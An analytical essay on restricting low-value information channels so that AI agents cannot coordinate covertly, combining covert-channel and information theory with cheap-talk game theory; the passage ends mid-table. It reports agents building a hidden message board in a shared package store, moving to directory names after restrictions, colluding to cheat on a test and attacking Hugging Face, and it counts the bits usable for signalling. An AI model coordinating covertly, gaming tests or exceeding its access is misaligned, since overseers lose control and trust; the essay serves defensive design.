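# Restricting Low-Value Information Channels to Curb Covert Coordination Among AI Agents

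## Shared channels and how much a free choice can say

AI agents that work for the same organisation usually share some infrastructure. They post to common logs, send requests to the same APIs (the interfaces through which one program asks another for a service), and read and write the same files and memory. These channels serve ordinary purposes, such as keeping a record of orders or letting one agent continue another's work. But almost every message leaves some detail open, such as which of two acceptable labels to use, how to order three tags, or when to post. An agent may settle such a detail by habit, at random, or in a way that another agent can read as a signal while the people responsible for the system see a normal message. Restricting low-value information channels closes off details that the organisation hardly needs, which leaves agents less room to coordinate without its knowledge.

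Suppose a manufacturer has two AI purchasing agents, each buying parts for a different plant. Both record their orders in one log, which the warehouse reads to plan deliveries. The company compares the prices they pay and investigates when one pays more than the other for the same part. This check depends on each agent searching for a good price on its own. If both accept the first quote they receive, both may overpay, but the gap between their prices shrinks and the check finds nothing. To do this without being caught, each agent has to know when the other has stopped searching, and the company has given them no way to discuss it. But every log entry needs a priority code, and the warehouse treats two of the codes alike for routine parts. The agents could come to use one of these codes to signal a full search and the other to signal that they took the first quote.

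The company in this example is the *principal*, the party that the agents work for and that the log is meant to serve. The log is a *shared channel* because one agent can write to it and the other can read it. The priority code is a *free choice* because the task accepts either value. If the agents use the code to align their purchases, that is *covert coordination*, acting together through signals that the principal has not approved and does not recognise.

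A real system has many such channels. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, count seven places where information from one agent becomes available to others: the final output, messages between agents, the arguments an agent passes to a tool, the results the tool returns, shared memory, visible reasoning and execution logs, and the files or other artifacts agents produce. They study ordinary disclosure, in which one agent forwards a confidential value to another that should not have it, but a covert signal would have to travel through the same places. Tool arguments and shared memory consist mostly of typed fields, and a designer can list the permitted values for each. Outputs, messages and logs consist largely of prose, which can be phrased in too many ways to list. Most of these channels also have no specified recipient, so an overseer who suspects a signal in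 a log entry cannot tell from the entry which agent was meant to read it.

### Lampson's bill

Computer scientists studied this problem long before AI agents existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure it would not pass the data to the program's owner. He called this the confinement problem. He noted that a program that leaks data will generally leave no evidence, unlike one that does its job badly, which at least produces wrong results.

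Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The program can write the customer's data into a file that belongs to its owner, or send the owner a message, but a careful system can block both. The customer cannot block the bill, because the owner needs a copy to collect payment, and the program can encode the data in the amount. If the customer would accept any amount from $100.00 to $100.99, the program has a hundred amounts to choose from and can use the last two digits to pass on any two-digit number. He thought that restricting the form of bills could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that cutting it to zero would take much stronger measures.

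The strongest measure Lampson considered was to forbid the program to call any other program. He rejected this as impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system can leak data. He instead proposed a principle he called masking, under which the customer determines what goes into each channel. The customer works out the bill from published prices and the owner accepts or rejects it, much as companies do with purchase orders. Where full enforcement is too demanding, Lampson suggested a less demanding alternative, which was to accept some leakage and limit how much the channel could carry.

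Principals of AI agents will often find themselves with the cheaper alternative. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, retells the story with a customer who cannot calculate the bill and can check only that it looks roughly plausible. This customer has lost the option of masking. What remains is an upper bound on the leak: the most that one bill can carry, multiplied by the number of bills. The company with the purchasing agents is in much the same position. It can tell whether a log entry is acceptable, but it has no view on which of several acceptable entries the agent ought to have written. (Schroeder de Witt also argues that a single bit can do serious harm if it answers the right question.)

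Lampson sorted leaks into three classes. Storage is anything that one program can write and another can later read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, exist to carry information. Covert channels are "not intended for information transfer at all"; his example is a program's effect on the machine's load, which another program can observe. Under this scheme, the order log is a legitimate channel. Later definitions vary, and the US National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) sets out five competing ones. It also cites the Defense Department's criteria, under which a channel is covert if it lets a process transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. This wider definition suits agents better because it covers a signal in the order of the tags even though the log itself is legitimate. It also makes the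 principal's policy the test, so the same tag order would be harmless if the company had told the agents to use it that way.

The guide also separates *storage channels* from *timing channels*. In a storage channel, one process writes to a location, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. In a timing channel, the sender varies its use of some resource so that the receiver notices a difference in response times. The priority code in the order log is a storage channel, and the moment at which an entry appears is a timing channel. The guide says there is no fundamental theoretical difference between the two and keeps the distinction only for consistency with the Defense Department's criteria. For example, if the order log stamps each entry with the time of posting, that time becomes a stored value, which the second agent can read hours later without having watched the log. A designer who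 removes timing signals from message delivery therefore has to look at the timestamps as well.

### The prisoners and the warden

Lampson wrote from the position of a customer who wants to stop a leak. A second classic example, the prisoners' problem, adds someone who reads the messages. According to *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons formulated it in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but all their letters pass through the warden, who will put them in solitary confinement if he finds anything in cipher. They therefore have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent. Concealing the existence of a message in this way is called *steganography*. Cryptography would give the prisoners away because it conceals only what a message means.

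Simmons had in mind a case in which the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors were to report some facts, such as the number of missiles, but not others, such as their location. Each country had to consider whether the other's equipment could smuggle out forbidden data inside the permitted reports. Neither could solve the problem by banning the reports, because they were the purpose of the arrangement, just as a company can't ban an order log it needs.

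Anderson and Petitcolas distinguish a *passive warden*, who only reads the messages that pass, from an *active warden*, who also alters them. Wartime and postal censors were often active wardens. They deleted the X's that lovers put at the end of letters, moved the hands of watches in shipments, and rephrased telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient wrote back to ask whether father was dead or deceased. The reply suggests that the choice of word had carried a separate meaning, and that the censor destroyed it without knowing what it was.

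For agent systems, the main advantage of an active warden is that it can remove a signal without anyone having to decide whether the agents were signalling. An auditor who reads the order log is a passive warden and has to recognise a signal before acting on it. A program that sorts the tags alphabetically before the log stores them is an active warden, and it erases any meaning their order might have had. However, a censor who rephrases telegrams will eventually change something the recipient needed to know, and so will software that rewrites comments in a log.

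### Bits, entropy and capacity

Comparing remedies requires a measure of how much information a choice can carry. The standard measure comes from Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). A *bit* is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A choice among four equally likely options carries two bits, because two yes-or-no answers identify the option, and a choice among M equally likely options carries log₂ M bits. In Shannon's example, each of a teletype's 32 symbols carries five bits. He preferred the logarithm partly because it matches the intuition that two punched cards should hold twice as much as one. When two cards are combined, their numbers of options multiply, so the logarithms add.

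Shannon set aside what messages mean. He wrote that the significant fact for the engineer is that the sender selected the message from a set of possible ones. The theory therefore suits covert signals well. The order of three tags makes no difference to the warehouse, but whoever writes the entry still selects one of six possible orders.

Options are not always equally likely. *Entropy* extends the measure to that case. If the options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

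H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

The entropy of a choice is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log₂ M, when all M options are equally likely. If a purchasing agent normally uses one of the two priority codes nine times out of ten, the entropy of the code is about 0.47 bits. A warden who only reads the entries and checks that each code is acceptable still lets the agents send up to a full bit per entry. If the warden also checks how often each code appears, agents that want to escape notice have to keep to the usual pattern, which limits them to about 0.47 bits per entry.

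*Mutual information* measures how much one learns about one thing by observing another. It equals the uncertainty about the first thing before the observation minus the uncertainty left afterwards. If the two codes are used equally often and the receiving agent misreads one in ten, it learns about 0.53 bits per entry instead of 1. If its reading is no better than a coin toss, it learns nothing. In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, Metere (2026) tests a security vendor's filter for agents' outgoing messages by hiding bits in a message, passing it through the filter, trying to recover the bits, and computing the mutual information between the hidden bits and the recovered ones. The result is the *residual capacity*, which is zero when the filter has destroyed the channel.

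*Capacity* is the most information that a channel can carry reliably, per message or per unit of time. Shannon stressed that it is a maximum, which actual use may never reach. Noise lowers it. The sender can repeat the message or add an error-correcting code so that the receiver can repair mistakes, but this leaves less room for the message. Random noise alone therefore tends to slow a covert channel without closing it. Lampson made this point about signals sent through the load on a machine, arguing that any effect a program has on the load, however small, can carry data with a suitable encoding, though perhaps very slowly.

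One rule covers most of what follows. A choice among M equally acceptable options, read without error, carries log₂ M bits.

The rule sets an upper limit on what agents can send through the choice. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026), which deals with agents built on large language models (LLMs), uses the same quantity as a lower limit. If a system's rules permit M alternatives, an agent is free to take any of them, and the receiver can tell them apart, then log₂ M bits stay available whatever else the designer does. A remedy that leaves the choice open can make the signal harder to read, but to get below the lower limit, the designer has to reduce the number of alternatives or take the decision away from the agent.

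### Where the free choices lie

Tailor finds room for covert signals in wording, metadata, tool-call arguments, the way software lays out data, timing, and action plans that serve the task equally well. Metere's list for text includes the order of fields in a structured message, the choice between synonyms, message size and the interval between messages. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a study of the web requests that agents make, gives formulas for the theoretical capacity of several such choices. The table applies these formulas to the channels that agents share, and uses Shannon's rule where the choice is one of wording.

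| Free choice | Example in a log, API call or shared memory | Most it can carry per use |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Posting an optional note, or leaving it out | 1 bit |
| Order | The sequence of m tags or fields | log₂ (m!) bits |
| Wording | One of k comments with the same meaning | log₂ k bits |
| Length | One of b sizes that the reader can tell apart | log₂ b bits |
| Timing | One of b moments that the reader can tell apart | log₂ b bits |
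| Action | One of k equally good suppliers, tools or plans | log₂ k bits |

Presence is the smallest of these and the hardest to remove. Metere points out that an agent allowed to send a message can always leak one bit by sending it or staying silent, so he aims to make the leak too slow to be useful and does not promise to stop it. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a design for an operating system that hosts agents, likewise treats timing, size and presence as channels that a designer can narrow but not eliminate.

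The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of tags. Three tags have 6 possible orders, so the choice of order can carry 2.58 bits, while eight tags have 40,320 and can carry 15.3 bits. A designer who lets agents attach more tags to improve search results may add more covert capacity than useful description.

One can hardly count the ways to word a message. Shannon estimated that the structure of English determines about half of what people write, and that they choose the rest freely. Much of that free choice conveys content that readers want, but part of it is between phrasings that would serve equally well. Even layout can carry information. According to a story that Anderson and Petitcolas repeat, Margaret Thatcher grew so tired of leaked cabinet papers in the 1980s that she had word processors programmed to encode each minister's identity in the spacing between words.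 Identifying one minister in a cabinet of about twenty takes less than five bits, and a single page has hundreds of spaces.

The choice among equally good actions differs from the others because it is part of the task. Tailor gives a simplified case in which an agent can signal through the name it uses for a tool, the order of its metadata and the plan it selects. If the three choices are independent, the number of bits they can carry together is the sum of what each can carry. Software that puts every message into one standard form largely removes the first two channels but does not affect the third, because two plans that both achieve the goal are still different messages in standard form. The purchasing agents have the same freedom whenever two suppliers offer the same part at the same price.

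In tests, real signals fell short of these limits. Liang and colleagues tested six kinds of signal in an agent's web requests by trying to infer which of four options the agent had chosen. They got 3.6 per cent of the bits wrong when the signal was the choice of page, 20.4 per cent when it was the order of requests, which agents often send in parallel, and 26.1 per cent when it was timing, which network delays blur. If errors are random and affect zeros and ones equally, each binary digit sent delivers about 0.78 bits of information by choice of page, 0.27 by order and 0.17 by timing.

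These figures show that the table overstates what an observer can expect to read from live web traffic. But they are a poor guide to the order log. The agents in the test were not trying to signal anything, so nobody had added error correction. A log also preserves the exact order in which the agent wrote the tags, and the second agent can read them any number of times. For stored fields, it is safer to assume that the receiver makes no errors.

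### Counting the order log

The agent has four free choices in each entry it posts to the company's order log. It can use either of 2 acceptable priority codes, list 3 tags in any order, pick any of 8 standard comments that the warehouse accepts for a routine order, and post the entry at any minute within a 15-minute window.

| Detail | Acceptable options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Priority code | 2 | 1.00 |
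| Order of 3 tags | 6 | 2.58 |
| Comment | 8 | 3.00 |
| Posting minute | 15 | 3.91 |
| Whole entry | 1,440 | 10.49 |

The options multiply to 2 × 6 × 8 × 15 = 1,440, so for every order the agent can write 1,440 different entries that mean the same thing to the warehouse. That gives a bound of about 10.5 bits per entry (log₂ 1,440). A day has 1,440 minutes, so one entry would be enough to name an exact time, such as when both agents should stop searching for better prices. At 20 entries a day, the bound is about 210 bits, enough for 26 characters of text at eight bits per character. The posting minute contributes the most bits, although removing it would hardly affect the warehouse. The priority code adds the fewest, even though it probably looks like the most meaningful field to anyone who reads the log.

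The count leaves out two choices from the earlier list. Every order needs an entry, so the agent cannot signal by staying silent. The count also assumes one supplier is clearly best for each order. Where two tie, the agent can signal another bit.

The figure of 10.5 bits is an upper limit, which the agents can reach only if the four details are independent and the receiver can read each one. If the warehouse expects certain comments with certain codes, some of the 1,440 combinations will look odd, and the entry will carry fewer bits than the four details would separately. If a busy server delays entries so unpredictably that the second agent can distinguish only three five-minute blocks, the posting time carries 1.58 bits instead of 3.91, and the whole entry carries about 8.2.

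Above all, both agents need a *shared code*, a common understanding of what each choice means. Without one, the second agent sees that the first picked one entry out of 1,440 but learns nothing about why. Agents don't necessarily need to be given a code. *Despite Instructions* (2026) found in experiments that language-model agents can learn to communicate covertly through repeated interaction. A partial code can also be enough. Two agents that agree only on what the priority codes mean can send one bit per entry, which is all that the scheme with the first quotes requires.

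A principal can reduce the 10.5 bits in four ways. *Stripping* removes a field or detail that is of little use to the principal, such as the comment on a routine order. A *fixed form* allows only one way to express a given content, for example by putting the tags in alphabetical order and releasing entries at set times. *Rewriting* places an active warden in the channel, usually a program that rephrases free text before the other agent reads it. *Costly signals* leave the choice open but make the agent give up money, effort or reward, or risk a penalty, to use it, so that signalling is less often worthwhile.

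## Evidence that AI agents use shared infrastructure to coordinate

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged tens of thousands of messages through a server for distributing software. Nobody had told them to communicate or given them a channel for it.

The server ran Artifactory, a commercial product that stores software packages. OpenAI provided it so that agents in training and tests could install software without direct internet access. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, closed off from the others, but many sandboxes used the same package store. Agents could write to the store as well as read from it, which made it a shared channel like the order log, although it was meant to deliver software, not carry messages.

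### Notes in a package store

The first message appeared on May 12, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. An agent in a training run needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a note in the store asking for a copy. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and writing their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for fetching packages. The same credential let them leave files, so they could exchange messages without breaking into anything.

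An internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the improvised message board in late May. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert traced the activity to the board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded the store. OpenAI took the store offline the next day, and over July 5 and 6 it removed the shared credential from new workloads and restricted the types of requests agents could make. It also switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the old messages. Testing resumed on July 7.

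By July 8 agents were passing messages again, this time by creating directories and putting the message in the directory's name instead of leaving notes in files. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined this period for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that creating the directories took only the minimal permissions an agent needs to install packages.

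The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skills. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They mostly discussed how to pass by cheating. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for clues about how the test was scored.

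The agents also divided up work. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to collect information that only other agents could use. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, though they find it hard to say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

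The investigators' counts are more reliable than their description of what the agents were trying to do. They had a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that took some time to catch. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and estimated that they had slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

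### Readable messages that nobody was reading

The directory names were a covert channel because nobody had designed them to carry messages. However, the agents did not use steganography, and anyone who listed the directories could see the contents. The agents wrote in abbreviated English and often named both the sender and the recipient. They encoded the files they shared, mostly in standard formats, and the investigators decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 they identified. One agent described the store in its reasoning as "a covert mailbox among agents", so it understood that the channel was unusual.

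A passive warden would therefore have been enough to discover the board. OpenAI had no routine check of directory names, and the staff who had noticed the earlier board did not treat it as urgent. The company acknowledges that the leaders responsible for the response on July 5 and 6 did not know that the board existed or why communication between agents mattered. It also reports that it has since introduced monitoring that covers agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and that this monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

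Because the agents wrote in English, they also did not have to agree on what a code stands for, which is the main difficulty for the two purchasing agents using priority codes. New arrivals often seemed to understand messages that look too terse for an outsider to follow. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. If so, such agents may also need less practice than dissimilar agents to settle on a code for a narrower channel, although the incident did not test this.

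When the agents shared files, they generally used an alphabet of 64 characters, so each character carried six bits. At that rate, a directory name of 200 characters can hold 1,200 bits, more than a hundred times the 10.5 bits that an agent can hide in one entry of the order log.

Even so, directory names were less convenient than files. To share a file, an agent had to cut it into pieces and create a separate entry for each one. Between July 7 and July 13, the 5,161 files that the investigators identified took up 972,978 entries, or about 189 per file. Agents wrote scripts to split and reassemble the files. By the evening of July 9, the list of entries had reached 14 megabytes, and agents began to set up personal mailboxes so they would not have to read all of it. The extra work may have slowed the agents down, but they kept sharing files this way.

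The agents also had other routes left. Another group had started a board elsewhere in the same store about five hours before the main one, and some agents exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned communication through the store. That suggests the agents gathered where others already were, and a rule against long directory names might just have moved them to one of the alternatives.

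These events were not a clean test of whether restricting a channel only displaces the traffic. The measures of July 5 and 6 responded to a security breach and were not meant to stop agents from exchanging messages. They left the agents able to create entries that other agents could list, which is all that a message board requires. The agents that found the new route had also been in training while the old board existed, so they may already have learned to look for help in the store. A fair test would compare similar agents with and without a restriction aimed at their messages. On July 20, while responding to a security alert from the day before, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and it later removed the package store from that research environment.

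### Why the agents turned to the store

Many of the agents had tasks that they could not complete as instructed. OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks in its version of the test. These made up 22 per cent of all tasks, but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger allowances for reasoning were also more likely to take part. An agent that could not finish its task but had plenty of time left had both a reason to look for help and the opportunity to find it.

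OpenAI also looked for earlier signs of the behaviour in the reasoning that models had produced in training. In rare cases, agents had used improvised channels even when their official collaboration tool was switched off. Typically, one agent left a note in a shared service, as a reminder to itself or to see how the service worked. Another agent found the note, inferred that others were present, and began to use the service to collaborate. OpenAI gives an invented but typical example, in which an agent writes a web address containing its answer to one test question and a request for the answer to another. The address then appears on an index page that other agents can read.

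In one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind rose sharply, such as sharing data with agents that were not supposed to have it. Tracking only how often agents used improvised channels would have shown little change.

OpenAI attributes the habit to legitimate training, in which its models work with other agents through an official tool and collaboration helps them succeed. The models apparently also began collaborating in settings where they had no permission to do so, and further training reinforced this. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on OpenAI's own retrospective review, because the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The review also does not separate the effect of the collaboration tool from that of other pressures,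 such as rewards for solving tasks by any available means.

If the explanation is right, the principal faces a trade-off. OpenAI argues that communication between agents is not a problem in itself, because it lets models split a large job among several agents and finish it faster. Training agents never to communicate would give up that benefit. The alternative is to keep an official channel that people can inspect and make the unofficial ones harder to use.

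### Similar cases on public websites

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller example in the same month. It ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models and, unlike OpenAI, deliberately gave the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing website, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing what it had set up there, and later agents found and used them. The agents did not have to be running at the same time because GitHub kept the messages.

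In September, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reported about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a small, volunteer-run German wiki. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and used the wiki to share answers to web-search tasks. The researchers who found the posts think these agents were distinct from the group that attacked Hugging Face. Five days later, Slashdot's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten other websites in this way. Agents can therefore coordinate not only through the package store but almost anywhere they can leave text for others to find, including places that the principal does not own and cannot restrict.

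### Capability, willingness and spontaneous use

These incidents show what some agents did under unusual conditions, with hard tasks, long running times and relaxed safeguards. Controlled studies can vary the conditions, but they measure different things. A study may test whether an agent can send hidden messages, even if it never does so in practice; whether it accepts a private channel when offered one, even if it would not look for one; or whether it starts to coordinate when nobody has suggested it.

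The first studies examined capability. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani et al., 2024) tested whether language models could hide messages from an overseer and found that most had little ability to do so, though GPT-4 did markedly better than earlier models. Later experiments showed that agents can acquire this ability, including those in *Despite Instructions* and those of Mathew and colleagues (2025), who trained pairs of models to hide messages. These studies don't show how often agents would do so unprompted.

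Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, put language models into four-player games and offered one player a private channel to a partner of its choice. The channel opened only if both players agreed to use it. In the standard version, the offer described the channel as secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models accepted every time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused.

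The wording of the offer strongly affected how often models accepted the private channel. The table gives the acceptance rates for five of the larger models.

| How the offer described the channel | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret and unfair | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Private, with no mention of unfairness or rivalry | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
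| Secret and unfair, but not attributed to the game's designer | 52% | 96% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| With ethical concerns spelled out | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The two models that refused the unfair channel mostly accepted the same channel when it was described neutrally. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. This matters for shared infrastructure because logs and package stores carry no warning that using them to signal would be unfair. Spelling out the ethical concerns brought acceptance close to zero in all the larger models, but three of the four smallest still accepted the channel at least 62 per cent of the time. A clear instruction may therefore help, at least where agents have not already learned to ignore it.

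The offer is also an imperfect stand-in for covert coordination, because a player can reasonably take a tool offered by the game's designer as permission to use it. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell by about half when the offer no longer came from the designer, which suggests that permission had some influence on that model. The change made little or no difference to Gemini and DeepSeek.

Zeng and Rudzicz then let four small models continue playing with the channel open. In one of the games, players lay cards face down and make a claim about them, which the next player may challenge. Players who became partners challenged 97.6 per cent of the time before the channel opened and 30.7 per cent of the time afterwards. Their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. Almost three quarters of their private messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. This promise resembles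 the scheme of the two purchasing agents, because the game relies on players to check one another just as the company relies on each agent to search for a good price. But the models were small, the game was about deception, and Zeng and Rudzicz did not run the same test with stronger models.

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether agents use a private channel spontaneously. The agents had to cooperate on jobs such as allocating software tasks, moving patients between hospitals and scheduling meetings. In the control condition, all the agents talked on one public channel. In the test condition, two agents chosen at random also had a private channel, which the instructions described in neutral terms. In a third condition, the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward.

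To see whether the pair gained from this, the researchers calculated each agent's regret, the most additional reward it could have received by acting differently while the others acted the same. They measured the pair's advantage as the average regret of the other agents minus that of the pair. A separate language model read the conversations and scored them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

The pair's advantage rose in 15 of 19 models when the researchers asked for collusion and in 11 of 19 when they did not. The second figure is close to the half that chance alone would produce if the private channel had no effect. The average unprompted gain across all 19 models was 0.31 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so the experiment did not detect a real advantage. The conversation score did rise reliably, by 0.51 points. One model, GPT-4.1 mini, showed a significant gain in a longer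 follow-up, but Nakamura and colleagues had picked it because it had already scored high, and they treat the result as exploratory.

Even the rise in suspicious conversation is hard to interpret. In the researchers' example of an unprompted exchange, one agent tells the other which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicating work, which a principal would normally welcome. The private channel also gave the pair more room to talk, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of this extra room from that of secrecy. Their results suggest that agents with a private channel talk more like colluders but, on average, do not gain much from it when they have no reason to collude.

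The same study offers some evidence that reading the channel helps. When a monitor reported suspicious private messages to the whole group, the advantage of a pair told to collude fell from 3.80 to 0.42. Detection was easy because the messages were in plain English and the monitor did not have to find the channel.

The strongest evidence of spontaneous use is therefore still the OpenAI incident, in which the agents built a message board that nobody had offered them. But those agents could write whole sentences, as could the agents in the games and the cooperative tasks. None had to communicate through the order of three tags or a choice between two priority codes. The experiments on hidden messages suggest that agents could learn to use such choices, but not that they would do so once easier channels were removed.

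## When costless messages let agents coordinate

Two agents that can signal only through tag order or a priority code must agree on what each choice means and have a reason to believe each other's signals. Economists study both problems in work on *cheap talk*, meaning messages that are costless, non-binding and impossible for the receiver to check. A signal in the order log fits this definition because both priority codes take the same effort to enter, neither commits the agent to anything, and the other agent cannot see how long it really searched.

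### How a signal gets a meaning

People can sometimes coordinate without exchanging messages. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two couldn't arrange it beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, at noon. Schelling called such options *focal points*. People choose them because each expects them to stand out to the other.

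Priority codes can have focal points too. If the codes are 1 and 2, both agents may pair 1 with a full search because the company asked for a full search. Copies of one model are especially likely to settle on the same pairing.

When no option stands out, agents can still develop a code by trial and error. The philosopher David Lewis described the basic game in *Convention* (1969). A sender sees which of two states holds and picks one of two signals, neither of which means anything at the start. A receiver sees only the signal and picks one of two acts. Each state has one right act, and both players want the receiver to choose it.

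Suppose that the two states are equally likely and that each player keeps a tally for every option in every situation it can face. All tallies start at one. A player chooses among its options in proportion to their tallies, and after a successful round it adds one to the option it used. Five rounds might go like this:

| Round | State | Signal | Act | Success | Chance of success in the next round |
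|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | | 50.0% |
| 1 | 1 | A | 1 | Yes | 51.4% |
| 2 | 2 | A | 1 | No | 51.4% |
| 3 | 2 | B | 2 | Yes | 55.6% |
| 4 | 1 | A | 1 | Yes | 58.7% |
| 5 | 2 | B | 2 | Yes | 62.5% |

After ten such successes in each state, the chance reaches about 85 per cent. Different early rounds could have led the players to the opposite code, which works just as well, so an auditor cannot work out what the signals mean from their names. Lewis's game also has an equilibrium with no code, in which the sender uses the same signal in both states and the receiver ignores it. Neither player gains by changing its behaviour alone, but when the two states are equally likely, players who learn by keeping tallies in this way do not get stuck there.

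For the purchasing agents, the state is whether the first agent searched fully or took the first quote, and the act is whether the second agent searches or stops. The company's own price check could supply the feedback. The agents learn that they failed to match if the company opens an investigation, and that they succeeded if it doesn't.

### When the agents' aims differ

Lewis's players want the same thing. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much a sender will reveal when it wants something slightly different from the receiver. In the standard version of their model, the sender knows a state θ, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The receiver chooses an action a and wants it to equal θ, so its loss is (a − θ)². The sender wants the action to be higher by a fixed amount b, its *bias*, so its loss is (a − θ − b)². For example, θ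 might be the best time of day to stop searching for quotes, and the sender might want the receiver to stop slightly later.

Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains θ, not its exact value. If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would add b to each one, and the receiver would learn to discount them. The sender has no reason to exaggerate the interval, because reporting the next one up would move the receiver's action by more than the sender wants.

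The number of intervals follows from the sender's position at a border between two of them. The receiver responds to each message with the midpoint of its interval. A sender exactly on a border has to be indifferent between the two midpoints, so its preferred action, θ + b, must lie halfway between them. This makes each interval longer than the one before by 4b. If the first has length ℓ, then N intervals have a total length of Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b. The total has to be 1 and ℓ has to be positive, so N intervals are possible only if

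2N(N − 1)b < 1.

When b = 0.05, three intervals give 0.6, which satisfies the condition, and four give 1.2, which does not. The sender can therefore convey at most three messages, with borders between the intervals at about 0.13 and 0.47. Conveying more messages requires closer aims. According to *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026), b must be below 1/4 for two messages, below 1/12 for three and below 1/24 for four. If b is above 1/4, the sender conveys nothing, and the receiver does best to ignore the sender.

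A cap on the number of messages therefore matters only if it is below N. An entry in the order log can take 1,440 acceptable forms, but with a bias of 0.05 the agents would use the equivalent of three. The company could cut the acceptable forms from 1,440 to three without reducing the information one agent passes to the other, so it would have to set the cap at two or one to have any effect.

Real senders can reveal more than N allows. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* describes laboratory tests in which people conveyed less as their interests diverged, as the theory predicts, but consistently more than it allows. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark for the honesty of language models, uses N to detect the same behavior. A model that separates many more intervals than N is revealing more than a purely strategic sender would.

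The formula also covers only a single message, and a longer exchange can do better, as Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory. At b = 0.1, one message can separate only two intervals. In an arrangement devised by Krishna and Morgan, the sender first reveals whether θ is below 1/5. If it isn't, a lottery decides whether the sender may say more. A sender with a low θ would rather admit it than risk losing the lottery and being grouped with all the higher states. Both sides end up better off than with the best single message. They can run the lottery themselves by each naming a number from 0 to 99 at the same time and using the last two digits of the sum. Limiting each message may therefore achieve less than it appears to if agents can exchange many.

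### Colluders who want the same thing

When b is zero, the sender has no reason to exaggerate, and only the number of available messages limits how precisely it can inform the receiver. With M messages, the agents do best by dividing the range into M equal intervals, each of width 1/M. A number drawn uniformly from an interval of width w has a variance of w²/12, so the receiver's mean squared error is 1/(12M²). The table compares this error with the lowest achievable when the sender has a bias of 0.05.

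| Messages allowed | Bits | Mean squared error, b = 0.05 | Mean squared error, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0233 | 0.0208 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.0159 | 0.0093 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0159 | 0.0052 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0013 |

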